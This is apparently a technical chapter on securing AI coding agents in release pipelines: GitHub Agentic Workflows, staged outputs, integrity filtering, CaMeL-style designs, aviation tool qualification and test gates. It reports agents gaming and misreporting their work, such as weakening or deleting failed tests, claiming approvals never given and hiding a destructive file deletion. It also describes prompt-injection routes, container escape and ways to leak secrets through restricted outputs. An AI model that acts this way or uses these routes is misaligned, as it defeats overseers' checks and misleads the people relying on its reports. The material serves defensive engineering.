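GitHub has narrowed this channel for other projects too. Its notice *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (June 2026) says that workflows that outsiders can start may no longer write to the cache of a project's main branch. This would have blocked the attack on Cline. But the rule depends on what starts a workflow, not on what the agent reads. Scheduled workflows can still write to the cache, so an agent that runs every night and reads strangers' issues could pass altered files to a release job.

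## Isolating the agent and staging its writes

GitHub closed one channel when it stopped outsiders' workflows from writing to the shared cache, but it left others open. A team can instead remove an agent's ability to change anything directly and allow it only a few outputs, which trusted software checks before applying. GitHub Agentic Workflows takes this approach with coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, which it runs inside Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. GitHub (2026) has offered it as a public preview since 11 June.

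### The trouble with an ordinary job

All the programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions job share one virtual machine, with its files and environment variables. GitHub regards this as a feature for deterministic steps, which run fast and can easily use each other's output. An agent that can run commands gets the same access, so an injected instruction can make it look for secrets in settings files, SSH keys, logs and Linux's records of running programs.

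### Three layers

GitHub divides the protection into three layers. Each one limits the damage if a layer above it fails.

| Layer | What it controls | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The stages of a run, and the data each stage may pass on | Components keep their limited connections and credentials |
| Configuration | Which components run, how they connect and which credentials each one gets | The containers stay apart, though one may have a connection or credential it should not have |
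| Substrate | Separation of memory and communication, enforced by the virtual machine, the kernel and three trusted containers | Possibly nothing in the layers above |

If the workflow's author switches off the default limit on how many changes the agent may propose, that is a planning failure. The agent could then propose fifty changes, but it would still have no credential to make them itself. Letting the agent connect to any website is a configuration failure. The agent could then send the source code anywhere, but it could not read the memory of the container that holds the model's key.

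A kernel flaw that let the agent escape its container would be worse, because the agent could then reach the keys in the other containers. On GitHub's hosted runners, the agent should still be unable to reach the credential for making changes, because the job that uses it runs later on a fresh machine.

### From a bug report to a running agent

The company with the graded release pipeline could use this system for its patch agent. The author describes the task in a text file, with a header that lists the agent's tools, the websites it may reach and the outputs it may produce. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary Actions workflow. In strict mode it rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of websites. It also pins each ready-made action to the hash of one version, so the action's publisher cannot change the pipeline later.

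An attacker who could edit the compiled file could remove the limits. The compiler therefore stores a hash of the settings, and the system checks that hash before each run. The check does not help if the attacker controls the whole project, so GitHub also recommends code review and protected branches.

Suppose a customer reports that the program crashes on empty files. In a public project, the agent can by default read only content at the "approved" level or above, so it cannot see the report. A maintainer reads the report and attaches a label that the company uses to mark endorsement. The company has also set the workflow to start when someone attaches that label.

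The opening jobs check that whoever triggered the workflow has a suitable role, and clean the report's text. They disable mentions that would notify people, convert HTML tags to plain text, remove links to unlisted sites and cut very long text. GitHub labels the result "Safe for AI consumption", which is too strong, because an instruction in plain English contains no tags or links and so passes through unchanged.

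Ordinary workflows have become somewhat safer to trigger too. GitHub announced that from 2 December 2026, Actions in public projects would by default block the pull_request_target trigger, which runs a workflow with the project's own permissions when an outsider proposes a change.

### Inside the agent's job

The agent runs in its own container, and three trusted containers control its contact with everything else:

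- The **firewall** gives the agent a private network with one exit, which leads only to listed websites.
- The **tool gateway** runs the agent's tools in further containers and keeps their credentials. The agent calls the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.
- The **API proxy** passes requests to the company that hosts the model.

An agent has to call its model constantly, and each call needs a key, which the agent could leak if it had it. The agent therefore sends each request to the proxy without the key. The proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the model's answer.

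An injected program cannot steal a key that is never in its container, but it can still use the proxy. GitHub warns that the proxy does not authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so any code running there could make model calls at the company's expense. Default spending and time limits, a crude form of temporal partitioning, contain that damage. GitHub stops a run after $10 worth of credits, a workflow after $50 in a day, and the agent's job after 20 minutes.

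Other vendors document similar designs. NVIDIA's OpenShell keeps real model keys outside the sandbox and blocks every outgoing connection that a policy does not allow. The policy can also specify which program may use a connection. If only the package installer may reach the package site, an injected script can't use a different program to send data there. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for Claude Code users, also covers isolation, credential management and network controls.

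As a compromise, GitHub shows the agent the runner's own file system in read-only form, with empty folders covering selected parts. Coding agents need compilers and other tools, and many of them break in a bare container. Installing everything again inside the container would duplicate the runner's setup and require more firewall exceptions.

GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* lists the home folder, the workspace and the temporary folder as places that have to stay writable. Many programs keep settings and caches there, so a later step in the same job may read something the agent has changed. The agent cannot see the connection that controls Docker, the software that runs the containers, because it could use that connection to start a new container with access to the whole machine.

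GitHub's description of the security architecture says that the agent's container receives a subset of the environment variables, but GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* says that it receives all of them. Because these variables often contain passwords, a company should list the ones its own agent actually receives.

### What the agent may read

Integrity filtering applies GitHub's five levels of trust while the agent works. When the agent requests the comments on the bug report, the request goes through the tool gateway. There, a guard labels each comment according to its author and any endorsement. A reference monitor then compares those labels with the agent's minimum level and removes any comment below it. The model never receives the removed comments, and the gateway logs each removal.

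The reference monitor only compares sets of labels, without interpreting them. According to GitHub, this keeps the monitor small and lets developers add a new data source by writing a new guard. Designers of aircraft kernels keep them small for a similar reason.

Some of the rules can conflict, so their order matters. A ban on an author overrides everything else. A refusal label comes second, and a maintainer can attach one to hide an item from agents even if someone has already endorsed it. Trusted-author lists and approval labels count only if neither a ban nor a refusal label applies.

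The filter has several gaps:

- Private projects have no minimum level unless the author sets one.
- The filter covers content from GitHub. A web page on a permitted site can still contain an injected instruction.
- Steps that run before the agent get a weaker filter, which applies the minimum level but not the lists of banned authors and refusal labels, according to GitHub. Such a step could save a banned author's text in a file that the agent then reads.

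Integrity filtering also does not prevent data leaks. At first, GitHub only tracked where private data went, but the 1 October version of its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes a default rule that stops a workflow from sending private data to public places. Workflow authors can switch this rule off, except in strict mode.

### Staging the patch and applying it

The agent fixes the crash, runs the tests and calls a tool to open a pull request, GitHub's term for a proposed change that others can review. A staging server checks that the call has the right fields and adds it to a list instead of opening the pull request. When the agent's job ends, Actions saves the list and the patch as an artifact.

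The specification forbids passing these staged writes to the next job through environment variables, a network connection or a shared folder. They go through artifact storage instead, because it keeps a record and controls access.

A separate job then checks for signs of attack. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that by default this job uses a model to check the output for prompt injection, leaked secrets or malicious code. The model normally runs on the same AI engine as the agent, so one cleverly worded sentence might mislead both. Teams can add conventional scanners or use them instead of the model.

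If nothing stops the run, a final job applies the change. It has its own credentials, with permission only for the kinds of write that the author declared. The specification sets out seven steps in a fixed order:

1. Check that the request has the required structure.
2. Count the requests of each type and compare the totals with the limits.
3. Clean all text fields.
4. Remove links to sites that are not on the author's list, if there is one.
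5. Check that the agent may write to the project it has named.
6. Replace temporary references, such as one to an issue that does not exist yet, with real ones.
7. Send the request to GitHub.

A request that fails any of the first six steps never reaches the seventh. Other requests can still go ahead, unless the agent has exceeded a limit, in which case the job rejects the whole batch. The defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allow one new issue, one comment and one pull request per run. They also allow ten pull requests to be closed and an unlimited number of code-scanning alerts, so an author should check each default.

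The staging server also enforces the limits, so the agent can correct a mistake while it is still running. The later checks matter more for security because the staged list is in the temporary folder, which the agent's container can normally write to. An injected agent might therefore be able to edit the list without going through the server.

The run in this example produces a pull request that links back to it. The pull request opens as a draft by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. A maintainer can then review the patch before any high-grade step uses it.

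### What changed after March 2026

GitHub's first full account of this architecture dates from March 2026, and the specification has changed many times since. These changes affect the separation most:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Agents' saved notes are divided by integrity level |
| 19 April | An agent may request that a pull request be merged |
| 15 May | A workflow may continue, with a warning, after threat detection fails |
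| 31 July | Each type of output may have its own credentials |
| 7 August | The system removes undeclared fields from requests and recalculates some file details itself |
| 15 August | An agent may request approval of a waiting workflow run |
| 12–21 September | Tighter rules on which issue or pull request an agent may change |
| 23 September | Defences against fake copies of a project in the workspace |

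Some of these changes strengthen the boundary. Under the September rules, an agent triggered by an issue can change only that issue unless the author has explicitly allowed any target. Google's issue labeller lacked such a check.

The staging server now runs in its own container. In the version GitHub published in May, it ran in the same context as the agent.

The defences added on 23 September address a subtler attack, in which an agent creates a workspace folder with a settings file that falsely identifies the folder as a copy of another project. Trusted software might then mistake the agent's files for that project's code, or run a command hidden in the settings. The system now checks the compiler's list of project folders before searching the workspace, and reads only the one setting it needs. According to the specification's description of this threat, the staging server holds a GitHub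 token and later uploads changes. This is hard to reconcile with the specification's rule that write credentials stay in the later jobs.

Other changes give agents more influence. In February, ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported that GitHub never merged an agent's pull requests automatically and always required human approval. Since April, an author has been able to allow automatic merging under conditions such as passing tests, completed reviews and a list of files the change may touch. GitHub still labels this output experimental.

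The May change lets a workflow continue after a failed threat check if people can review the result. For example, the system attaches a warning to a new issue and turns a direct change to an existing branch into a separate pull request. It still cancels some outputs, including approval of a waiting workflow run.

### Notes that outlast a run

An agent can save notes for later runs in a folder that Actions stores in its cache. Without separation, an agent that reads strangers' reports could leave false notes for one that works only on reviewed code. Since March, the specification has required a separate branch for each integrity level. A run at the approved level can read notes from approved and merged runs but can write only to the approved branch.

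The specification calls the danger a violation of Bell–LaPadula, a model of secrecy, but the rule it adopts is Biba's ban on reading down.

The provisions for older caches weaken this rule. If a restored folder has no branch records, the setup step files everything in it under "merged", the highest level, even though, according to the specification, nobody knows the origin of such data. A run that finds no saved notes for its own level may also fall back on any cache whose name starts with "memory-", including caches from lower levels.

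In theory, these provisions could together lead a high-level run to treat a low-level agent's notes as merged. If the agent deleted the branch records, the system would still save the folder, and a later high-level run might restore it. GitHub intends to remove the fallback in a future major version. Until then, a company with strict requirements could turn off saved notes for its most trusted workflows.

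### Choosing a boundary

GitHub's design combines several kinds of boundary, and a team that builds its own has to choose among them.

| Boundary | What the agent may still share with trusted steps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate job on the same machine | Kernel, leftover files, network ports, container names | Cleaning up between jobs |
| Container | Kernel | Setup, and tools that break |
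| Fresh virtual machine | Online caches, artifacts and credentials | Hardware support, and preparing each machine |
| Separate account | The machine, unless another boundary divides it | Managing more credentials |

Separate jobs offer little protection if they share a machine. *Running GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw) on self-hosted runners* describes how one workflow can delete files that another is using when a company runs both at once on its own machine. GitHub designed gh-aw for hosted runners, where every job gets a fresh virtual machine, so all compiled workflows use the same folder, network ports and container names, and each deletes the folder during setup. This failure requires no attacker, and testing either workflow alone would not reveal it.

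**A container** separates files and network access but shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let the agent escape. gVisor reduces this risk by itself handling most of the requests a program would otherwise make to the host's kernel. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the documentation of a project for running agents on clusters of machines, shows that an administrator can turn on gVisor with one setting. Some functions stop working under gVisor, including direct port forwarding to the sandbox.

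**A fresh virtual machine** has its own kernel, and small ones add little overhead. Augment Code reports that Firecracker, software that creates these "microVMs", starts one in at most 125 milliseconds, runs it at more than 95% of the processor's normal speed and adds about 5 MB of memory. The starting time does not include loading compilers, libraries and the project's code, which could take much longer.

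GitHub Agentic Workflows added Docker microVMs as an option in July 2026. Docker (2026) tested them on a small Java program with a deliberate bug that let people register the same email address twice by changing its capitalization. The agent had full administrator rights inside the microVM and used them to start a real database for its tests. It found and fixed the bug, the complete test suite passed, and the workflow finished in 11 minutes and 16 seconds.

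The author had allowed changes only in the source code folder, and both files in the draft pull request came from that folder. This shows that an agent can do useful work under strong isolation, but it does not test security, because nobody attacked the agent. Companies that use their own runners need machines that support hardware virtualisation, and the workflow needs Docker credentials.

A microVM protects later work only if someone discards it. AWS offers microVMs that can run for up to eight hours. Users can suspend and resume them with their contents intact. This helps with long tasks, but a resumed machine also keeps any file the agent created because of an injected instruction. Under the low-water-mark policy, the agent would still be at the low level when it resumed.

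**A separate account** limits what the agent can do elsewhere, whatever happens on the machine. Since July, GitHub has let workflow authors give each type of output its own app, with its own permissions. An attacker who steals the credential for posting comments cannot use it to start another workflow. This only works if the accounts are separate, and Cline's nightly and production tokens were not.

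An agent that runs commands and reads text from strangers needs both a fresh virtual machine and separate credentials, because they block different channels. A virtual machine alone would not have protected Cline, since the altered libraries came through a cache outside it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated over shared infrastructure. A team should therefore list the resources its machines share as carefully as those its programs share.

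### Permitted outputs and custom steps

Even with perfect isolation, a bad patch could still get through as a properly staged pull request. The specification accepts the risk that an agent may produce content that looks legitimate and stays within every limit but is wrong for the situation. Limits on the type and number of writes reduce the damage one run can do, but they don't establish whether the patch is correct.

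Some permitted outputs also affect what other agents and workflows do. Suppose the triage agent may add any label, and the company uses one label to endorse reports for the patch agent. According to GitHub's documentation, endorsement depends on the label, and no check is described on who added it. A stranger could then write a report that persuades the triage agent to add the label, which would allow the patch agent to read the report. The company can prevent this by leaving the endorsement label off the triage agent's list of allowed labels.

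Outputs that start or approve other workflows need similar care. An author who lets the patch agent start the release workflow makes an exception to Biba's ban on calling up, even though the request passes through all seven steps.

Custom steps can reopen channels that the standard design closes. Workflow authors can add ordinary steps before the agent and custom jobs after it. A custom job receives the agent's output and runs whatever code its author wrote, with whatever credentials the author supplies. For example, a job that inserts the agent's summary into a command would recreate the prompt-to-script flaw that Wang and colleagues found in hundreds of projects. GitHub says custom steps and integrations need separate review.

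Workflow authors can also disable the agent's firewall or the threat check with a single setting. A pipeline's use of GitHub Agentic Workflows is therefore weak evidence that it is well separated, much as conformance to ARINC 653 does not establish robust partitioning. A reviewer has to read the compiled workflow and check which protections are on, which outputs the agent may produce and which custom code handles them.

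## Checking agent output before a trusted step uses it

Isolation does not make an agent's patch correct, so before the build uses the patch, the company needs evidence that the agent is reliable or a check of the patch itself. Aircraft and car makers face the same choice whenever a software tool takes over part of an engineer's work, and their standards have rules for it.

### When an aviation tool needs qualification

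Tool qualification is the process of establishing that a project can rely on a tool without verifying its output. DO-178C sets out when a tool needs it, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out how to do it. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains the three criteria that DO-178C uses:

- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could introduce an error. A generator that turns diagrams into source code is an example.
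- **Criterion 2:** The tool could only miss an error, but developers also use its result to justify skipping or reducing some other work.
- **Criterion 3:** The tool could only miss an error, and developers rely on it just for the check it performs. An example is a program that compares source code with a coding standard.

The criterion and the software's assurance level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Rapita Systems and Pothon set out the combinations:

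| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 2 is stricter at Levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and a tool of this kind removes one of them.

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group. TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box and requires no evidence of how its makers developed it.

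None of this applies if someone independently verifies the tool's output. The Forum gives the example of a compiler, which produces the program that flies. Aerospace projects still typically use unqualified compilers, because they test the finished program. For a tool that could miss errors, the independent verification also has to confirm the activity that the tool replaced.

### An agent that writes code and an agent that judges tests

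If the company's program were Level A flight software, the patch agent would meet criterion 1, and it would need TQL-1 if nobody checked its patches. To reach TQL-1, its makers would have to write detailed requirements for the tool and verify its design and code against them. No such requirements exist for language models or other neural networks. If the company independently verified every patch, the agent would not need to be qualified.

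If another agent decides whether the tests are sufficient, it cannot put an error into the program, so it would need a less demanding qualification level. This would be TQL-5 under criterion 3, or TQL-4 if the company also skipped code reviews whenever the agent approved the tests. But even at TQL-5, the company must state what the agent should do and show that it does so in the environment where the company uses it. "Recognise when tests are sufficient" is hard to turn into a testable requirement.

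Verifying the agent's verdicts instead would mean assessing the tests again, which takes about as much work as doing without the agent. Checking an agent's output saves effort only when it is easier than producing that output. The company would do better to ask this agent to write missing tests. A conventional tool can measure whether a new test runs any code that the existing tests don't, and a useless test does little harm.

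### Tool confidence in cars

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result by combining two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL). ZVEI explains that engineers first rate the tool's impact. The tool is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related element or fail to detect one there, and TI1 otherwise. They then rate their confidence that something would prevent or detect the malfunction, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low). A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. Any other tool needs qualification, and gets TCL2 if it is rated TD2 or TCL3 if it is rated TD3.

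ZVEI rates the same code generator under four arrangements:

| Check on the generated code | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |
| Full verification by tests, reviews and static analysis | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| Full verification by a checker made for this generator | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| Comparison with the output of a second generator | TD1 | TCL1 | No |

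The patch agent fits the first two rows well. The last row fits poorly because it assumes that two generators are unlikely to fail in the same way, and two agents running on the same model easily could. Two correct patches also seldom match line by line, so the company would have to compare what the patched programs do.

The agent that judges tests resembles another of ZVEI's examples, a static analysis tool that misses an error no other test covers. ZVEI rates that tool TCL3.

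These ratings apply to a whole process, and ZVEI warns that changing the process can invalidate them. If the patch agent performs well for a year and the company then drops code review, the agent's rating can go from TCL1 to TCL3 even though the agent has not changed.

### Six kinds of check

The table lists the checks roughly in order of how much passing them establishes, from least to most. Human review is last because only a person can judge whether the company wants the change.

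| Check | Example in the release pipeline | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The agent's answer is a list of labels in the required structure | A well-formed wrong answer |
| Fixed list of allowed values | Every label is one of twelve | The wrong choice among allowed values |
| Comparison with an independent source | The hash of a new library matches the one its publisher lists | An error in both sources, such as a library that was malicious when published |
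| Recomputation | A clean machine runs the tests again instead of accepting the agent's report that they passed | Errors in the tests or in other inputs that both runs share |
| Proof checking | A small program verifies each step of a proof that the code meets its specification | A specification that leaves something out or asks for the wrong thing |
| Human review | A maintainer reads the patch | Subtle faults, especially when the reviewer is tired or rushed |

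Format checks and checks against fixed lists take milliseconds, so they should run first to catch obvious failures before the slower checks run. They suit small outputs such as labels. A patch needs at least recomputation, because almost any text can be a valid patch.

Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. A proof that passes is therefore as reliable from an untrusted agent as from an expert, though it covers only the stated property. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents an agent harness, the program that calls the model and runs its tools, with computer-checked proofs about how information flows through it. In tests on banking tasks, attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

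### A gate for issue labels

An issue labeller shows how much a simple gate can do. Assume that the company allows 12 labels and at most three per issue. After the agent answers, a deterministic script does the following:

1. Read the answer as a list, and reject it if the structure is wrong.
2. Remove duplicates and put the labels in alphabetical order.
3. Reject the answer if more than three labels remain or if any label is not among the 12.
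4. Take the issue number from the event that started the workflow, and ignore any number the agent supplies.
5. Send GitHub the script's own copy of each label, so that no text from the agent reaches the command.

The number of answers that can pass is the number of ways to choose zero, one, two or three labels out of 12:

1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299

An attacker who fully controls the agent can therefore convey at most log₂ 299, or about 8.2 bits, per run through the labels. A free-text summary of 200 characters could carry more than 1,300 bits, enough for an instruction to another agent. Without the second step, the script would keep the agent's order, which would allow 1,465 possible answers, or about 10.5 bits.

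The limit applies to each run, so an agent can leak more information over several runs. A random password of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits. An agent that could read it could encode it in the labels of 29 issues, and anyone could open 29 issues. The company must therefore still keep secrets out of the agent's job.

The gate also doesn't check whether the labels are right. If an issue should get "bug" and "security", the other 298 answers also pass. An attacker could get a serious security report labelled "question" so that nobody reads it for a week.

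Microsoft's FIDES, a system for controlling agents, draws on the same idea. It attaches type information to the security labels on data, so that a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). *The LLMbda Calculus* objects that nobody can tell on any given run whether such an answer is a harmless exception or a real leak. That risk is acceptable for issue labels, but a single bit is enough to do damage if it decides whether to release a payment.

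### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A gate checks the model's answer after the model has read the attacker's text. Designers can also arrange the agent so that the text has little influence on what the agent does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

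| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before any tool returns untrusted data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
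| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text | Change a value that the privileged model handles without seeing it |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the steps before the deletion |

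### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known "code, then execute" system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only a value.

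For the issue labeller, the program might be:

```
report = read_issue(412)
labels = quarantined_model("Choose up to three labels", report)
add_labels(412, labels)
```

The privileged model wrote these lines before anyone opened the report. An instruction hidden in issue 412 can change the value of "labels", but it cannot add a fourth line or redirect the third line to another issue.

Dangerous values can cause harm even when the program's steps are set in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address and sends Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel could supply a different address, and the program would send the message there without any change to its steps. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies policies,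 such as a ban on sending messages to an address from an untrusted source.

### What CaMeL costs

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that in the original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. The same agent without a defence completed 84%.

Later tests found larger losses in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. Because the adapter came from a competing project, this result may understate CaMeL's performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) used a different benchmark, in which one agent delegates industrial tasks to four others. With its policies switched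 off, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that switching the policies on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

Better models seem to reduce the problem, but some of it comes from the design. The privileged model must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of each output's format. There are also tasks an agent cannot plan in advance. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, where the right tools depend on what the list contains.

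CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it processed 2.82 times as much input text and generated 2.73 times as much output text on the median task.

Benchmark attacks are becoming too weak to show how much a structural defence such as CaMeL helps. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this does not make the model immune, since attackers who adapt their methods to the model have broken every leading model tested. A structural defence is more useful against those attackers, because it does not depend on the model recognising the attack.

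### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the database, one coordinated, and one sent messages. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two as harmless data. The coordinator then put the summary, with the planted instruction still in it, into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The release pipeline would have the same weakness if the triage agent's summary of a bug report became the patch agent's instructions.

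The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and separate data. The receiving agent's privileged model sees the instruction, which the interpreter prevents from containing anything that came from a tool. The privileged model can refer to the data only by name. No attack in the researchers' tests succeeded against this version, but it lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

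*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies two leaks in the way CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it under a secret condition. If the condition is false and the variable stays unchanged, its value also reveals the condition but isn't marked. The second leak is in the ordinary program around the interpreter, which retries after a policy blocks an attempt. Each refusal can reveal one bit, so an attacker can use the retries to collect a whole secret.

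Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect because they act on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and adds a cross-check between two models, one examining the screenshot and the other the page's code. Fake cookie banners and altered pixels still got past this check.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a map of every path execution could take, and a conventional model checker tests each path against rules about the order of steps. For example, a company could require review before deployment. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program.

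The strict patterns suit the triage agent better than the patch agent because a triage program has the same three lines for every issue, while an agent that fixes bugs has to read code and error messages to decide what to do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only one of the six patterns, the dual LLM, to software engineering. For patches, most of the protection has to come from checks on the result.

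### Tests the agent cannot edit

An agent can make a failing test pass by fixing the program or by weakening the test. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies the check while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, lists how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
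|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan chose its scenarios to measure cheating, so the rates may not carry over to everyday work, but even a rate of 0.8% would mean eight bad patches in a thousand.

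Similar behaviour occurs at low rates in real sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. Others claimed approvals that reviewing agents had not given. A gate should therefore look up approvals and test results itself rather than take them from the agent's summary.

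Instructions can reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest wording cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions. These tasks reward finding a way around obstacles, which probably raises the cheating rates.

Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 33% cheated in the first round after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it, even when the record marked it as rejected. A company with several patch agents should therefore hide rejected patches from the others.

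Since neither good models nor strict prompts are enough, the tests and the pipeline definition have to be outside the agent's write access. One workable arrangement is:

1. Take the tests, their settings and the pipeline definition from the approved main version of the project, and never from the agent's copy.
2. Reject any patch that changes files outside the permitted source folders.
3. Run the tests on a fresh machine that holds no credentials for signing or deployment.
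4. Compare the list of tests that finished with the list that should have run.
5. If a patch needs different tests, have a person approve the new tests as a separate change first.

The settings matter because a single line in them can make the test program skip a test. The fourth step is necessary because the agent's code runs during the tests, so a patch could end the test program early with a success exit code. A gate that checks only the exit code would accept that patch.

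An agent can also write code that gives the right answers only for the inputs in the tests it has seen. Making the tests read-only does not prevent this. A second set of tests that the agent never sees makes this much harder, as long as the failure messages do not reveal the inputs.

### Provenance and signatures

After the checks, later steps need to know that the program they receive is the one that passed. Build provenance is a record of how and from what source a program was built. SLSA, an industry framework for protecting the software supply chain, defines levels of assurance for it. SLSA's *Build* track has four:

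| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The build platform is hardened | Tampering during the build |

With signed provenance, the deployment step can check that the expected pipeline built the program from the source version the reviewer approved. If an agent left its own app.zip in the build folder, the file would have no matching provenance record, so the deployment step would reject it.

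Two attacks in 2026 show how little this reveals about the program's contents. In May, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a group of popular web-programming libraries. SLSA (2026) explains that they first poisoned a build cache that the release workflow shared with less trusted workflows, much as in the attack on Cline. When the release workflow restored the cache, the attackers' code took a publishing token from the runner's memory. The packages carried valid provenance that named the correct project and workflow, but according to SLSA, that provenance did not protect users.

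In June, someone used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious code to several projects without code review. The code ended up in at least 32 packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the packages' provenance was accurate because Red Hat's own pipeline had built them.

The June attack would succeed even on a perfectly secure build platform, because the bad code was already in the source. A valid signature does not prove that anyone reviewed the source, that the tests were adequate or that the program is safe. SLSA treats code quality and the trustworthiness of developers as separate questions. Version 1.2 adds a track for source code, which addresses part of the gap.

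The company should therefore sign an agent's patch only after the checks have passed, and the signing step should look up the recorded approval for that exact version. If the signing step signs whatever the build produces, a bad patch will carry the same valid signature as a good one.

### How well people review agents' changes

Most pipelines end with a person who reads the patch, but there is little direct evidence on how well people review agent-written changes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. Neither group reports an error rate. Efroni adds in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) that human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking.

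An invented example shows why the reviewer's habits matter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patches are bad, that the tests catch 90% of those, and that a careful reviewer catches 80% of the bad patches they read. If the two checks are independent, five bad patches pass the tests and one gets past the reviewer. If the reviewer approves everything that passes the tests, all five get through. Even a careful reviewer may miss the same patches as the tests, because a fault too subtle for the tests is often hard for a reader to see.

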